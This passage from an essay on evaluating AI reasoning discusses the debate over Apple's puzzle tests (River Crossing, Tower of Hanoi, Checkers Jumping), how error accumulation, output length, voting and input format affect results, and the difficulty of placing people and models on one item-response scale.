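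In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For larger groups, the boat held three people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat of that size. The original tests included these cases and counted them as failures. The item response curve for an unsolvable puzzle is flat at zero for people and machines alike, and even a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. Lawsen doesn't report how often models gave that answer.

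Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave only solvable crossings to another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs, but the boat in that case had four seats, which makes the puzzle much easier. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning.

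The puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible, which fully explains the zeros on them but not why the models Apple tested failed with three to five pairs. Gemini found four and five pairs with three seats hardest, but it had little trouble with three pairs and two seats. The failures with three to five pairs may therefore have reflected the particular models rather than a limit of all reasoning models.

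### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of the answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length.

Lawsen suspected that the models had run out of space. At about ten tokens (the units of text a model produces) per move, 12 disks require roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 require 82,000, which exceeds Apple's limit of 64,000. But Lawsen conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model's output had broken off with the explanation "to avoid making this too long".

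Shojaee and colleagues replied that the failures began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A model that stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list, so early stopping can't explain these errors.

The replication supports this reply. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and then let it continue from the resulting position, which kept each answer short. It still consistently failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking the rules. Answer length may have contributed to some failures, especially on the largest puzzles, but it wasn't the main barrier at eight disks.

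Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is a fair substitute, and so an accommodation, if the test is meant to show whether a model knows a method. It is a modification if the test is meant to show whether the model can carry out a long series of steps correctly, because a computer then carries them out. Shojaee and colleagues meant to test the second ability, and compared using tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They added that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. Giving models the solution method did not improve their performance.

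A sharp drop in success doesn't require a sharp drop in ability, however, because one mistake ruins the whole solution. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
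| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This formula doesn't fully fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly. If that means 95 percent of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of about 66 percent for eight disks, yet almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its reasoning were correct. Its first error also came after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Larger puzzles must therefore have made individual moves harder too, or changed the model's approach.

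### Long solutions in 2026

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a more detailed model, in which small random errors accumulate, does fit the decline well. The AI models tested had to give the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks numbered in random order so that reciting a memorised answer wouldn't work. Small errors could therefore be enough to cause the collapse, although other explanations might fit too.

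Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found sharp declines on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a system that really reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests superficial pattern matching. But they also note that independent errors on individual moves produce a sharp collapse, as in the table. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the decline which explanation is right. Stronger models released since then may get further in a single answer.

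Models get much further if they don't have to give the whole solution at once:

| What the model has to produce | Tower of Hanoi result |
|---|---|
| The whole list of moves, in Apple's tests | Collapse from about 7 or 8 disks |
| A few moves at a time, without checks | Failure at about 8 disks |
| A program that prints the moves | 15 disks, in a few trials |
| One move at a time, with voting | 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without an error |

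The last result comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). They used a separate request for each move, discarded suspicious answers, and repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) helps explain why this works. The researchers gave models the solution strategy and the current position, and asked for a single move. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any move. If errors are independent, a majority of 21 answers will be wrong about once in seven million moves. Voting thus removes most of the random errors that ruin a long answer.

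Voting can't correct an error that a model makes consistently. Pushkin and Abbé found such errors in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a line have to change places. On a few moves, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so more votes made the wrong move more likely to win. It did better when it also had to predict the next several moves. Combining these predictions from neighbouring positions solved the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour in 76 percent of runs, while voting on single moves never solved it.

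The million-move solution shows that a language model can choose individual moves reliably enough to solve a very long puzzle. But an outside program stored the position and counted the votes, so the model no longer had to keep track of a long solution by itself. If keeping track is part of reasoning, the result is an achievement of the whole system and not of the model alone.

### Puzzles that people see and models read

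Someone who plays Checkers Jumping sees coloured pieces on a board. A model usually receives a row of letters, such as R for red and B for blue, and has to rewrite the whole row after each move. According to Pushkin and Abbé, most of the errors in this puzzle came from rewriting the row, not choosing the wrong move. o4-mini sometimes left out an R when copying a long block of them, which made the board one square too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add a B.

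A person sliding checkers along a real board can't lose one by miscounting, but might well miscount when copying 13 identical letters by hand. In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, and o4-mini mainly made errors in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but haven't tested whether this helps.

If it does, the original letters were an access requirement unrelated to planning. A thorough experiment would give people and models both versions and measure the differential boost, as with reading a test aloud. It could also use Firestone's second remedy and have people work from letters alone, without a board. Apple's paper tested only models, so it doesn't show how many people could write down 255 Tower of Hanoi moves correctly without seeing the disks.

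Progress on such puzzles is therefore hard to interpret. In the 2025 tests, models began to fail at Checkers Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves. In Pushkin and Abbé's 2026 tests, GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 of each, which takes 323 moves, in 80 percent of runs. But the model was newer, it had received the strategy, and it worked in short stretches with repeated checks, and the results don't show how much each change contributed. A difference in format also affects ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people see as pictures and models often receive as rows of digits.

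### When people are the excluded side

Some modern tests, like the fast arithmetic in Turing's example, demand more speed or stamina than most people have. A person making one move per second would need 12 days without a break to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Failing to finish would show that the person got tired or had other things to do, not that they didn't understand the puzzle. A test with 200 questions in ten minutes allows three seconds per question, which is too little time for most people to read them, and their curves are flat for every question they don't reach.

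Speed also matters in video games. Firestone notes that programs that beat the best players may see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person can. Strategies that some experts found almost nonsensical may make sense for a player with these advantages. To find out whether the programs also plan better, researchers could slow them down and restrict their view. Without such limits, a program's win shows only that it is better at the game as played, though that may be enough for a tournament organiser.

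The breadth of knowledge a test requires is a less obvious barrier for people. Developers often test models with multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects. Suppose a test covers 50 subjects, and a lawyer who also studied history gets 90 percent right in those two and 30 percent in the other 48. She scores 32 percent overall. A group of specialists, each answering only the questions in their own subject, would score 90 percent. A model that scores 80 percent is far ahead of the lawyer but behind the specialists.

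Both comparisons can be useful, since an employer may want to know whether a model could replace one person or a whole department, but neither shows that the model reasons better than the lawyer. For a test of reasoning, having studied 50 subjects is an access requirement that almost no one meets, and the lawyer's results in law and history are better evidence of her ability.

### Putting people and models on one scale

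Item response models seem to offer a more precise comparison, because they estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In 2016, Lalor and colleagues used people's answers to estimate the difficulty of questions about the meaning of sentences, and then placed a computer system on the people's scale. In 2024, Gor and colleagues analysed how people and AI systems answered quiz questions. They used several dimensions of ability instead of one, and found that the two groups were strong on different kinds of question.

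That finding is a problem for any single scale. In this invented example, all questions follow the Rasch model and have the same difficulty within each type:

| Type of question | Average person | Model | If these questions are the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following changes in a situation | 73% right | 27% right | The person is 2 units ahead |
| Recalling obscure facts | 27% right | 73% right | The model is 2 units ahead |

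If the analyst uses equal numbers of both types of question and assumes that their DIF cancels out, the person and the model get equal ability estimates. A different mix would put one of them ahead, which is the anchor problem again. It may be better to report two abilities, though each also needs questions that work alike for people and models.

Takayama and Shimizu extend the approach to models whose answers are recorded in different forms, but they do not include people on the scale. For some models they know only whether each answer was right, while for others they also know the probability the model gave the correct option, so a probability of 0.7 can count as 0.7 of a right answer. Combining the two kinds of data lets them compare more models, but both kinds must reflect the same underlying tendency to answer correctly. They also state that using one set of question difficulties for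 all test-takers assumes measurement invariance.

Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to answers from two public leaderboards that used the same questions, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing procedures. If the procedure can shift the scores of language models, it could also affect a comparison between models and people, who read the questions on a screen, get tired and can't report exact probabilities. They define ability as performance on a particular set of questions under a given procedure, and warn against treating it as general intelligence. To put people on the same scale in this limited sense, researchers would need to test them under a comparable procedure and check which questions work the same way for people and models.
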